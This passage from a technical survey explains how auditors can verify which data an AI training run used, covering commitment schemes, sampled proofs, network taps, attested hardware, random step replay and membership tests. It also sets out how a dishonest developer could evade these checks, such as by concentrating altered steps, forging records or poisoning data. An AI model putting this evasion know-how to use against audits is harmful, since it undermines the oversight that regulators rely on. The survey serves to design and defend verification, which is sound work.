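A loader proof shows which examples the trainer recorded, but not which the processors used. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to connect the two without proving every training step. The trainer commits to its data in advance, publishes hashes of intermediate values throughout the run, and proves only the pieces of the computation that the verifier picks at random. A separate device hashes the traffic between the machines. The paper is a blueprint and covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

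### The commitment and the first step

Before training, the trainer publishes one hash:

h = H( H(spec) | R(dataset) | R(W_0) )

Here R(dataset) and R(W_0) are the Merkle roots of the training data and the initial weights. The specification, spec, describes one training step in machine-readable form, including the model's layers, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, the batch size and the shuffling seed. The specification stays private, and the verifier sees only its hash.

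To tie h to a real computation, the trainer makes what the paper calls a genesis proof:

1. The verifier waits until h is public and then picks random positions in the dataset.
2. The trainer collects the examples at those positions and runs one full training step on them, starting from W_0.
3. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that each example sits at its claimed position under R(dataset), that the step followed the specification, and that it produced the weights W_1.

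The trainer cannot prepare the result in advance, because it does not know the positions when it publishes h. It cannot swap in other examples either, because their Merkle paths would fail verification. W_1 then becomes the first link in a public chain of hashes that runs through all of training.

The genesis proof shows that the trainer holds the committed data and can run the committed procedure on it. It does not restrict what the trainer does in later steps or show where W_0 came from, so a trainer could commit to weights from an earlier run on unfiltered text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of the weights' origin as a later upgrade, which would require an exact public description of how the trainer generated them.

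### Sampling the rest of the run

At every later step, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in each layer, including the layer's input and output, and the trainer adds the roots to the public chain. The verifier commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the chain is final, so the trainer cannot predict which steps, layers and entries it will have to prove.

For a sampled step, the trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the computation on its GPUs and gives the intermediate values to the proof program. The program checks these values against the published roots and recomputes a random selection of them, including 4,605 entries from each large matrix multiplication. The chance of missing every wrong entry is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the entries are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are.

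Sampling whole steps has the same limitation. If 1% of steps are bad and the verifier samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. But a single bad step in a run of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of being sampled.

The trainer also has to keep the weights for any step that the verifier might sample. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy takes about 810 gigabytes. Under the design, the trainer keeps the last 100 copies, which take 81 terabytes. Keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. If the trainer deletes old copies, either the verifier has to sample each stretch of the run before its copies are deleted, or the trainer has to be able to recompute the missing weights exactly from checkpoints.

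### Why the record needs an outside witness

The trainer writes all these hashes itself, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worry that it could invent a consistent record for a computation that never ran on the machines in question.

A witness can help detect undeclared training, for example. Suppose that between recorded steps 5,000 and 5,001, the trainer runs 300 extra steps on excluded documents and continues from the resulting weights. Only one transition in the record is false, so a sample of steps would probably miss it. But the extra steps cause 300 extra rounds of messages between the machines, so a device that counts rounds would record more rounds than there are declared steps. The count would not reveal extra steps that the trainer ran on another cluster before copying the weights back.

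The paper offers two kinds of witness. One is a passive tap, a device that copies the signals on a network cable without altering them. The other is an attested network card, which has its own processor and signs a statement of which firmware it is running.

| | Passive tap | Attested network card |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The verifier owns and installs it | The trainer's machines contain it |
| Basis for trust | Physical inspection | The manufacturer's keys and secure start-up |
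| Main weakness | Someone still has to build an open, formally verified model that is fast enough | Tampering with the firmware or the supply chain |
| Intended use | The long-term standard | Early adopters with existing clusters |

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card hashes only about 10 gigabytes a second according to the paper's figures, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link can carry. A purpose-built tap might reach 100 gigabytes a second. The tap is better against a government or a large company, which might be able to alter firmware, but a regulator could start with cards much sooner.

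Other designers have avoided tapping the links between machines. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put their taps at the edge of the data centre to hash everything that enters or leaves, and they leave taps between machines to later work. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya explains that internal traffic is harder and more expensive to tap because its bandwidth is much higher. The edge design also protects the trainer. A passive splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so the trainer can check that only the correct hashes leave the building.

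An edge tap could show what text was available to the machines, whatever the loader did with it. If a data centre started with empty storage, every document used there would have to cross the edge, and the verifier could check a sample of the incoming traffic against D. This would not work if the trainer also filtered the raw collection in the same building. The verifier would also need evidence that the storage started empty. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory and disks with random data and then asking for random pieces of it under a time limit.

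### One training example, from leaf to wire

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a two-layer network on two machines. Suppose the training example is x = (2, 1), and machine 1 holds a layer with the weights (1, 3) and (−2, 1). Multiplying gives 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 and −2·2 + 1·1 = −3. The ReLU activation function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (5, 0). Machine 1 sends these two numbers to machine 2, and the tap hashes the message on the way.

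If the verifier picks the first output, a complete proof makes six checks:

| Check | Value | Must match |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | (2, 1) at its position | The root of the dataset |
| Input | (2, 1) | The root of machine 1's input |
| Weights | (1, 3) | The root of the current weights |
| Multiplication | 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 | The root of the layer's output |
| Activation | ReLU(5) = 5 | The root of the activations |
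| Traffic | 5 at the expected place in the message | The tap's root |

The program printed in the paper starts with the input and leaves out the membership check, so it would not detect the use of data excluded from a filtered corpus. Suppose the trainer uses an excluded example, (4, 1), and publishes the resulting roots. The first output is now 7, machine 1 sends 7, and the tap records 7. Everything is consistent except that (4, 1) has no path to the root of the dataset. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang clearly intend to include the check, because their formal definition requires every batch to follow from the dataset root and the seed, but anyone who implements the printed program will have to add it.

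In a real language model, the first layer receives a list of numbers for each token, which the model looks up in a table of weights called the embedding. The proof must therefore also show that looking up the committed tokens in the committed table gives the numbers that entered the first layer.

A document's effect on network traffic is also less direct in practice. In the example, each machine holds different layers, so the activations for x travel between them. Many large runs also use fully sharded data parallelism, in which machines process different examples and each stores part of the weights. The machines then exchange weights and gradients, and each gradient is a sum over many examples, so no gradient message carries a single document's contribution alone.

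Even finding a known number in the traffic is an unsolved engineering problem. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums that match no committed array. The paper suggests modifying the library, adding a layer that sends the tap a standard copy of each message, or persuading NVIDIA to support a fixed format.

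### How many examples the verifier must open

The sampling plan was designed mainly to enforce limits on training compute. A trainer who secretly uses α times as much data as it declared goes undetected after Q random openings with probability α^−Q. The verifier therefore needs seven openings to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 to detect a 10% increase. Excluded documents may add far less data. If they add 0.01%, the verifier needs about 46,000 openings for the same confidence.

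Membership paths need so few constraints that the trainer could prove membership for every example instead of a sample. It would publish each batch's leaf hashes along with the other roots, and use a lookup argument to show that all these leaf hashes are in the retained corpus. The sampled proofs would then only need to show that the machines used the tokens behind those hashes. This would prove the loading link in full and leave sampling to test the updating link, where a full proof is infeasible.

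### Getting the same bits twice

All of this requires the trainer to repeat a step and get exactly the same numbers, because a change in one bit gives a different hash. GPUs do not do this by default. They round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

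In some GPU programs, the software and the size of the arrays fix the order of addition. In others, the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains. The trainer has to replace these with slower versions that add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 GPUs, and found 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Olmo 3's main stage uses sequences of 8,192 tokens and its last stage uses sequences about eight times as long, so these figures may be too low for such a run.

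Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the operation that lets a model relate tokens to one another. *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic mode can reduce this pass's throughput by up to 37.9%. The scheduling in *DASH* makes the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as it was before.

The measurements do not cover tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between the GPUs in one machine. NVIDIA's switches can add up the pieces in hardware, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the results varied for arrays larger than 128 megabytes. The settings that fixed this reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a special program for the task but have not yet tested it.

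Their design relies on the same switch feature to add gradients in a fixed order under fully sharded data parallelism, where they found almost no slowdown. But *Purlin* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, says that the feature's order of addition is unspecified, as far as its authors know. It is encouraging when repeated runs agree, but a verifier would want NVIDIA to guarantee the order, because otherwise an honest trainer could fail a challenge.

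There is good evidence that exact repetition is possible at scale. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) gets identical results from different numbers of GPUs by always adding numbers in the order set by one fixed tree. The method is for running models rather than training them, but the proposed program for tensor parallelism would use a similar idea.

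Repeating a step on another manufacturer's chips is harder, because different manufacturers' chips round differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did it for 200 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model, on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Its method computes sums without intermediate rounding. Across three models, this made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower at the larger input sizes. The method works with 4-bit numbers, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal checks 16-bit ones. Narrower formats make the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

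### The estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give estimates for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Slowdown of training | About 2–10%, mostly for exact repetition |
| Proof of one sampled step | 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints |
| Time for that proof on 1,024 GPUs | About 7 hours |
| Merkle paths, as a share of that proof | Under 0.1% |
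| A mix of small and large challenges | About $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months |

The slowdown for exact repetition comes from measurements on the much smaller model. The other figures are mostly calculations, and some are inconsistent with each other, such as the 75 constraints for one hash and the 1,500 for a path of 30. With either figure, the paths make up less than 0.1% of the proof.

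A bigger gap is that the calculation seems to count the paths but not the hashing of the data at their ends. To check one output, the proof needs a whole row of inputs, which can be 16,384 numbers long. If each hash call takes in eight numbers, hashing the row takes about 154,000 constraints, a tenth of the 1.5 million for the multiplication. The column of weights needs hashing too. The true share for hashing is therefore probably nearer 10% than 0.1%.

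The figure of 2.6 × 10¹³ is also for a small batch of 2,048 tokens. The gradient for each weight is a sum over every token in the batch, so directly checking the same number of gradient entries for a Pythia batch of two million tokens would take about 30 times as many constraints in total. The trainer could avoid much of this by committing to partial sums and letting the verifier sample them.

These corrections make individual proofs more expensive, but they do not affect the slowdown of training, which makes up most of the estimated total. A verifier could also rely on many small challenges and few full steps. A proof of one matrix multiplication costs about $12 by the paper's estimate, compared with $14,000 for a full step.

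The 36-month timeline starts in June 2026 and depends on coordinated work on several open problems. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, similarly judged that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years of serious effort, but for a different system that uses special monitoring hardware and a separate data centre that both sides trust.

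### What is still missing

The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, in the number formats that GPUs use. Nobody had demonstrated one for a full language model. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems that prove whole updates have started with fine-tuning, where only a small adapter changes. The first target for the new proof is a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the gradients must match the GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

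The basic design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, selected while the model runs. The trainer would have to commit to these selections at every step and prove that they were correct. This is a serious limitation because some of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models.

Reinforcement learning is a problem for the membership claim because, in this later phase of training, the model learns from text it has just written, which cannot be in a corpus the trainer committed to earlier. The paper suggests committing to the random seeds used to generate this text. The trainer could then prove that a committed version of the model produced each text. The verifier would learn where the text came from, but not whether it contains hazardous information.

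Neither kind of witness can see the traffic between GPUs inside one machine, so tensor parallelism has no outside check. Training across several data centres would need witnesses on links that different parties control.

Hardware faults complicate the response to a failed check. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang expect perhaps 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a trainer could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them. That would be a weak excuse for a replaced document, because a random error might corrupt a token but would not turn a committed example into a readable text on making a toxin.

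### Running the loader in attested hardware

A trainer can run the loader and the training step in a trusted execution environment instead of proving the computation. A trusted execution environment is the kind of protected hardware that Laminator and PAL\*M use. The chip signs an attestation that includes a hash of the software it started.

Intel Labs' *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses such signatures to record each stage of a model's development. Each stage runs in a protected virtual machine, and a program hashes all its inputs and outputs. The program signs these hashes, together with a record of the software and hardware, using a key generated in the protected environment. Each signed record also includes the hashes of the earlier ones, so a verifier can trace a model back to its dataset through a public log. (Avramov and colleagues' system for proving search results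 is also called Atlas, but the two are unrelated.)

For a filtered corpus, the record would link the hashes of the retained corpus, the loader's code and the final weights. The verifier would still have to read the code, because the signature would be just as valid if the loader also opened an unrecorded file. If the code is sound and the hardware works as intended, the evidence covers every step of the run, so it would reveal even a single swapped batch, which checking only a sample of steps would probably miss.

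The overhead is modest in small tests. Spoczynski and colleagues report an overhead of less than 8% when fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. They also cite work on Llama 2 in which the overhead stayed below 10%. None of these tests resembles pretraining on thousands of GPUs.

Support for GPUs is the main technical gap. Spoczynski and colleagues could protect data moving between the processor and the GPU, but they said that attesting the GPU itself was difficult. PAL\*M later added an attested H100. A large training run also needs protection for the traffic among many GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues judge that NVIDIA's confidential computing lacks both the interface and the speed to hash that traffic continuously inside a machine. If NVIDIA added both, attested GPUs could cover the links that network taps cannot monitor.

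The verifier must also trust more parties. It relies on the chip makers to protect their signing keys and to ship correct hardware and firmware. In Atlas, it must also trust whoever runs the public log. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as the PAL\*M team does, and they also exclude side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections in this kind of hardware, especially for attackers with physical access to the machine.

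Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. That doubt is a good reason to prefer taps and proofs for a treaty. It matters less to a regulator or customer checking whether a company filtered its data, because they have little reason to think that Intel or NVIDIA would forge a signature for the company. For them, attested hardware in an independent cloud provider's data centre is probably more practical until someone demonstrates the missing proofs.

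## Checking a run by fingerprints and random replay

A verifier without attested hardware or a proof of the gradient steps can still test whether the recorded batches fit the model's weights. Choi and colleagues defined Proof-of-Training-Data in 2023 and proposed tests for it, but they did not prove that the tests meet the definition. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript of the run, which consists of the training data in order, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints.

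### Temporary overfitting

Choi and colleagues require the trainer to derive its random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(d_a) | r)

Here r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one document changes both, so a trainer can't finish a run and then look for a different dataset that would have led to the same weights. It also can't start from an earlier model's weights, because they wouldn't match the seed. But r has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a trainer could still try many seeds unless a public random number replaced r.

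To check that the trainer used the reported examples, the verifier relies on temporary overfitting. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for the examples in each 1,000-step stretch was highest at the checkpoint right after that stretch. Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly at larger sizes. Checkpoints made by interpolating between two real ones did not show it.

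The same effect can expose missing data. Suppose the verifier measures how much M rises over a stretch of training and finds the value that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Examples the trainer secretly skipped should behave like held-out ones, so if it skipped half of the stretch, at least 5% of the reported examples would fall below that value. If only 2% do, it skipped at most 20%. In the GPT-2 experiments, the verifier could use this estimate to distinguish honest stretches from those missing as little as 5% of the data, even though it tested only 1% of the examples. The tests took about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

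Added data is much harder to find than missing data, and it is the main concern for a filtered corpus. The verifier can measure the loss only on examples it has, and a trainer who adds excluded documents will leave them out of the transcript. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to a single stretch, the overfitting test did not detect it. But the weights moved unusually far between the two checkpoints, so the verifier could identify which stretch to retrain. A trainer could hide this movement by skipping as many permitted examples as it added, although the test for missing data might then flag the stretch. These checks would miss a modest addition to a few stretches.

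In the more recent *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a document's effect on a model fades. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for Ai2's OLMo 2 1B with thousands of documents swapped in, then compared the result with the original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps. A document's effect fell to 68% of its peak within 1,000 to 2,000 updates and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The peak was only about a quarter as high late in the run, when the learning rate was low. A verifier therefore needs frequent checkpoints and will have the most trouble near the end of training.

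Evidence that a model saw the declared data also doesn't show that the trainer followed the declared procedure, as *OVIG* points out. Its experiments included a trainer who knew the checks and pushed the gradients in a chosen direction. Proof-of-Training-Data failed to detect this manipulation in at least one setting.

### A signed record of every step

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, records every step as it happens and replays a few of them at random. Its main purpose is to make machine learning research reproducible, and it comes with a public leaderboard of certified runs.

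A recording program runs alongside the training code on the trainer's machine. At the start it records hashes of the initial weights and of the compiled program for one training step. It also measures the size of the compiled program, because a large one could contain a hidden corpus. It then does the following at every step:

1. It records hashes of the batch and of the optimiser's state, and a fingerprint of the weights.
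2. After the GPUs have carried out the step, it records the new state and weights in the same way.
3. It computes a random number from everything recorded so far and a one-time number registered with the verifier. With a probability of, say, 1%, this number selects the step for replay.
4. For a selected step, it runs the declared update again from the original weights, state and batch, and compares the results with the record. It also copies one randomly chosen weight into the record.
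5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it uses only once.

The trainer cannot predict which steps the program will replay, because the choice depends on results it has already recorded. The signatures and hashes form a chain, so removing or editing a record would break the chain.

The batch gets two hashes. One is an ordinary secure hash. The other lets a verifier search for a passage. For every run of L consecutive tokens, d₁ to d_L, the program computes:

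h = d₁·a^(L−1) + d₂·a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p)

With a = 10, L = 2 and a large p, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give the hashes 31, 14 and 41. To check whether a passage was in the training data, a verifier computes the passage's hashes and looks for them in the record. The search works however the loader packed the documents, because it covers runs of tokens rather than whole documents. If a hash is missing, no recorded batch contains that exact passage, since identical tokens always give the same hash.

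Copying all the weights at every step would take too long, so the program multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed random directions and hashes the results, called projections, to make the fingerprint. For example, with the single direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), a row with the weights (1, 2, 3) has the projection (2 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3. Changing the first weight to 2 changes the projection to 11/3. To alter the row and keep the projection at 3, a trainer has to change at least two weights, for example to (2, 1, 3). With l directions, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects.

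The program also checks that each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so no unrecorded steps can come between them. At the end, the verifier applies the same projection to the published weights and looks for the result in the record. A valid record is therefore evidence, though not proof, of every step from the recorded batches to the released model.

In Proof-of-Training-Data, the verifier does the retraining, so it needs the hardware to do so. Training Witnesses has the trainer's GPUs replay a step immediately after running it. The trainer doesn't have to keep terabytes of old weights, which the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires, and the verifier can check the record on a single processor core as it arrives.

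The system does not tie the batches to a Merkle root. The leaderboard can compare passage hashes with known corpora, but the secure batch hash includes a secret held by the recording program, so nobody else can match it to the leaves of a tree. A trainer with a committed corpus could have the program record leaf hashes too, then use a lookup argument to prove that they are all in the corpus.

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters while checking 1% of steps. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. These figures come from short runs of 100 million tokens on two GPUs, where the recording could overlap with communication between them. The overhead for trillions of tokens on thousands of GPUs could be quite different.

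In other tests, Liu and Sharma secretly added, replaced or removed training sequences. The system almost always detected changes at least as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It detected more changes than Proof-of-Training-Data, which could not reliably find additions. It was also much faster than a baseline that saves the full state of training for later challenges.

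### How many altered steps random replay finds

Suppose the trainer alters k steps, for example by training on excluded batches while recording permitted ones. The program replays each step with probability p, so an altered step escapes with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

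| Altered steps | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking 1% of steps will usually catch widespread cheating but will probably miss a few altered steps. To detect ten altered steps with 95% probability, the program would have to replay about 26% of the run, adding roughly a quarter to the computation.

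Detection depends more on the number of altered steps than on the number of excluded documents. Suppose a trainer wants to use 10,240 excluded examples in batches of 1,024. Detection is practically certain if it puts one example in each of 10,240 steps, but it goes undetected nine times out of ten if it fills ten batches with them. Liu and Sharma spread the changes in their data tests uniformly over the run, which is the easiest case for random replay, whereas a trainer that knew the formula would concentrate them in a few steps.

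*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact formula for a verifier who picks a fixed number of steps. A verifier who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5.00% chance of finding an altered step if the run contains one, 22.83% if it contains five and 40.85% if it contains ten. The simpler formula gives nearly the same results for p = 5%. Both formulas assume the trainer fixed the altered steps before the draw, and k counts only the steps that fail a replay. An excluded batch may influence the weights for the rest of the run, but every later step can still be computed correctly from the weights before it.

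Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of detection by having the trainer report the loss and the size of each weight update, so that the verifier can sample more heavily from steps with unusual values. For two kinds of altered learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the trainer skipped updates instead, the reported values were not unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. The experiments cover only fine-tuning. Training on excluded documents that resemble the rest of the corpus might not produce unusual values either.

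The detection formula assumes that replaying an altered step always exposes the change. Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem guarantees less, because a trainer might craft a change that leaves the projection untouched. The replay would then expose the change only if it affected the one weight copied into the record. If such a change touched 1% of the weights, the chance of detection per altered step would drop from 1% to 0.01%, and the check would catch a trainer with 300 such steps only 3% of the time. An ordinary gradient step changes most of the weights, so the formula should be roughly right for a trainer who just trains on excluded text. Liu and Sharma also tried to evade the projection by optimising a model with 100 million parameters against it, and the check detected every attempt they plot.

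### Trusting a program on the trainer's machine

All these probabilities depend on a recording program that runs on a machine the trainer controls. If the trainer could extract the program's signing keys, it could produce a flawless record of a run that never happened.

Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a zkVM, a system that produces a succinct proof that a program ran correctly. The practical version instead uses white-box cryptography for speed, scrambling the program so that its keys are hard to extract even for someone who can read all the code. White-box cryptography is a much weaker basis for trust, and the paper cites a 2003 design that cryptographers broke in 2004. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there best-effort.

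They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not carry out a full security audit, and this test is weak evidence of what a determined company could do in several months. The protection may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where forging a record would bring little gain, but a regulator would want something stronger.

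The recording program could instead run in attested hardware, or the verifier could replay steps in a data centre that both sides trust. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running of this kind could verify practically all properties of a training run. The trainer would have to hand over the full transcript. If the two sides' hardware rounded differently, the verifier would also need to know whether an approximate match is enough to identify the batch.

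Training Witnesses also relies on the verifier to inspect a copy of the initial weights and notice anything suspicious. Weights from an earlier run on excluded text could pass this inspection. For a model trained from scratch, deriving the initial weights from a seed, as Choi and colleagues do, would prevent this.

A trainer might also repeat the whole run until the program replays none of the altered steps. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt and treats an aborted run as a failure. That rule would be hard to apply to a run like Marin's, with its restarts and discarded branches. Liu and Sharma say that, at p = 1%, a trainer would need 100 full runs on average to get one clean record. The formula gives that number only for about 460 altered steps, and a trainer who altered ten would probably get a clean record on the first run.

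Queries about absent documents have a further condition. Liu and Sharma promise protection against a trainer who falsely claims to have withheld a document only for fully open training, where the verifier has the training data as well as the model. (Their overview is not quite consistent, since it also lists a check that test data are absent for models with only open weights.)

The passage hashes would not keep a private corpus secret in any case. In the example above, the third token minus 100 times the first equals 14 − 10·31 = −296, where 31 and 14 are neighbouring hashes. Since the tokens are single digits, the third must be 4 and the first 3. With a large p, the same subtraction works for a real vocabulary, so anyone who knows a and p and has the hashes in order can recover the text. A developer with proprietary data would do better to record salted leaf hashes and prove membership in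 zero knowledge.

### What the finished model reveals

Tests on the finished model do not depend on the trainer's records, but their false alarm rate is unknown for large commercial models. To show how a false alarm could arise, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data. The model would probably still predict the books' text better than the same text with the hero renamed, because it had trained on reviews and fan pages. Similarly, a model that seems familiar with a hazardous paper may have learned about its contents from permitted text.

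Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random strings planted in the data, statistical watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. For planted strings, the false alarm rate can be calculated by counting. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and a model assigns that number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives. If the model had not trained on the article, the chance of this would be at most 1%. An organisation that publishes hazardous documents could plant such numbers in them. A positive result would be strong evidence that a model had trained on the documents, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that it had not, because the trainer might have removed the numbers or the model might not have memorised them.

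Banaei and colleagues measured how well membership tests work under nearly ideal conditions. They matched documents by subject and difficulty into 7,814 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for training. Even with Ai2's otherwise identical run for comparison, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, if 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in training, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

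Whole collections are much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. With only an earlier public checkpoint for comparison, it needed 87 pairs for the same chance. The matching is essential because training on some arXiv papers also made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

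*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership tests, deals with part of this problem by drawing unused documents from the same sources as the training data and discarding those that overlap with it too much. A dishonest trainer can cause other errors by poisoning the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make membership tests perform well below chance.

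A membership test may fail because it is too weak, so its failure is not evidence that a model didn't train on a dataset. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque et al., 2026) presents a test called PRISM that looks for positive evidence of this. PRISM compares the model with a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset. For each model, it ranks the documents by how surprising their least predictable tokens are to that model. The rankings should be similar if neither model has trained on the documents, while training on them changes the ranking. In one experiment with Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the rankings of two Pythia models was 0.84, and it fell to 0.25 after one of them had trained on the articles.

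A low correlation could have other causes, so PRISM adds a third model. The verifier fine-tunes a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the model under test. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the original reference's than to the fine-tuned copy's, it probably never trained on the data. Shetty and colleagues tried this on eight datasets. For four Pythia models that had not trained on them, PRISM confirmed that every dataset was absent, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. For a 410-million-parameter model that had trained on all eight, no p-value was below 0.11, so PRISM did not wrongly report any dataset as absent.

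PRISM did worse with smaller reference models, wrongly clearing the trained model on three of the four datasets tested when the references had 70 million and 160 million parameters. The model under test was only about 6 times the size of the first reference and 2.5 times the size of the second. A verifier of a frontier model might have to use a proportionally far smaller reference, because few large models are known not to have trained on a given dataset. Shetty and colleagues did not test whether PRISM wrongly clears larger models that have trained on the data.

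PRISM also requires someone to train a model on the suspect documents, which a verifier may not want to do with hazardous text. And it assumes the trainer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so it could help show that a developer did not skip its filter altogether, but it cannot rule out that a few excluded documents got through.

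## Proving the gradients too, and whether an update identifies its batch

Random replay always leaves some chance that an altered step goes undetected. A gradient proof removes that chance by showing that every weight update is the correct result of the declared calculation on the recorded batch. Researchers have built such proofs for small networks and for fine-tuning language models, but proving a whole pretraining run still takes far too much computation. Even with enough computing power, a correct update would not identify the batch the trainer used if two different batches can produce the same update.

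### One commitment for the loader and the update

The loader proof and the gradient proof must refer to the same commitment to each batch. Let c_t be the commitment to the batch at step t, R the Merkle root of the retained corpus, and C_t a commitment to θ_t, which here includes the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The trainer proves that it knows a batch B_t and values θ_t and θ_{t+1} for which:

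1. c_t is a commitment to B_t, and every example in B_t is in the corpus under R.
2. C_t and C_{t+1} are commitments to θ_t and θ_{t+1}.
3. θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, B_t), where U is the declared update rule.

The proof for the next step starts from C_{t+1}, so the trainer cannot slip in an extra update between two steps.

The single-weight model from the first section predicts w·x, starts at w = 1 and has a learning rate of 0.05. If the record holds the permitted example x = 2, y = 6, the proof requires a new weight of 1.8. If the processors instead trained on an excluded example, x = 1, y = 7, the gradient is −12 and the new weight is 1.6, and the trainer cannot prove that 1.6 follows from the recorded example. The trainer could commit to 1.8 instead, but it would then have to continue from 1.8, and the excluded example would have no effect on the proved model.

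Proving the gradients shows that the proved weights follow from the recorded batches. This closes the gap between recorded and used data without any device on the network, though the processors may also have done other work.

Balan and colleagues note that the data can stay private in such a proof, with only its commitment made public. The training procedure, which developers often treat as a trade secret, has to be revealed because it is part of what the verifier checks. Reading it also lets the verifier catch code that doesn't train the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a trainer who submits "training" code that never computes a gradient and instead overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A proof that this code ran correctly would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the model was trained on the data.

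The origin of θ_0, the filtering of the corpus, the choice of batch order, and the match between the published weights and the last commitment still need separate evidence.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

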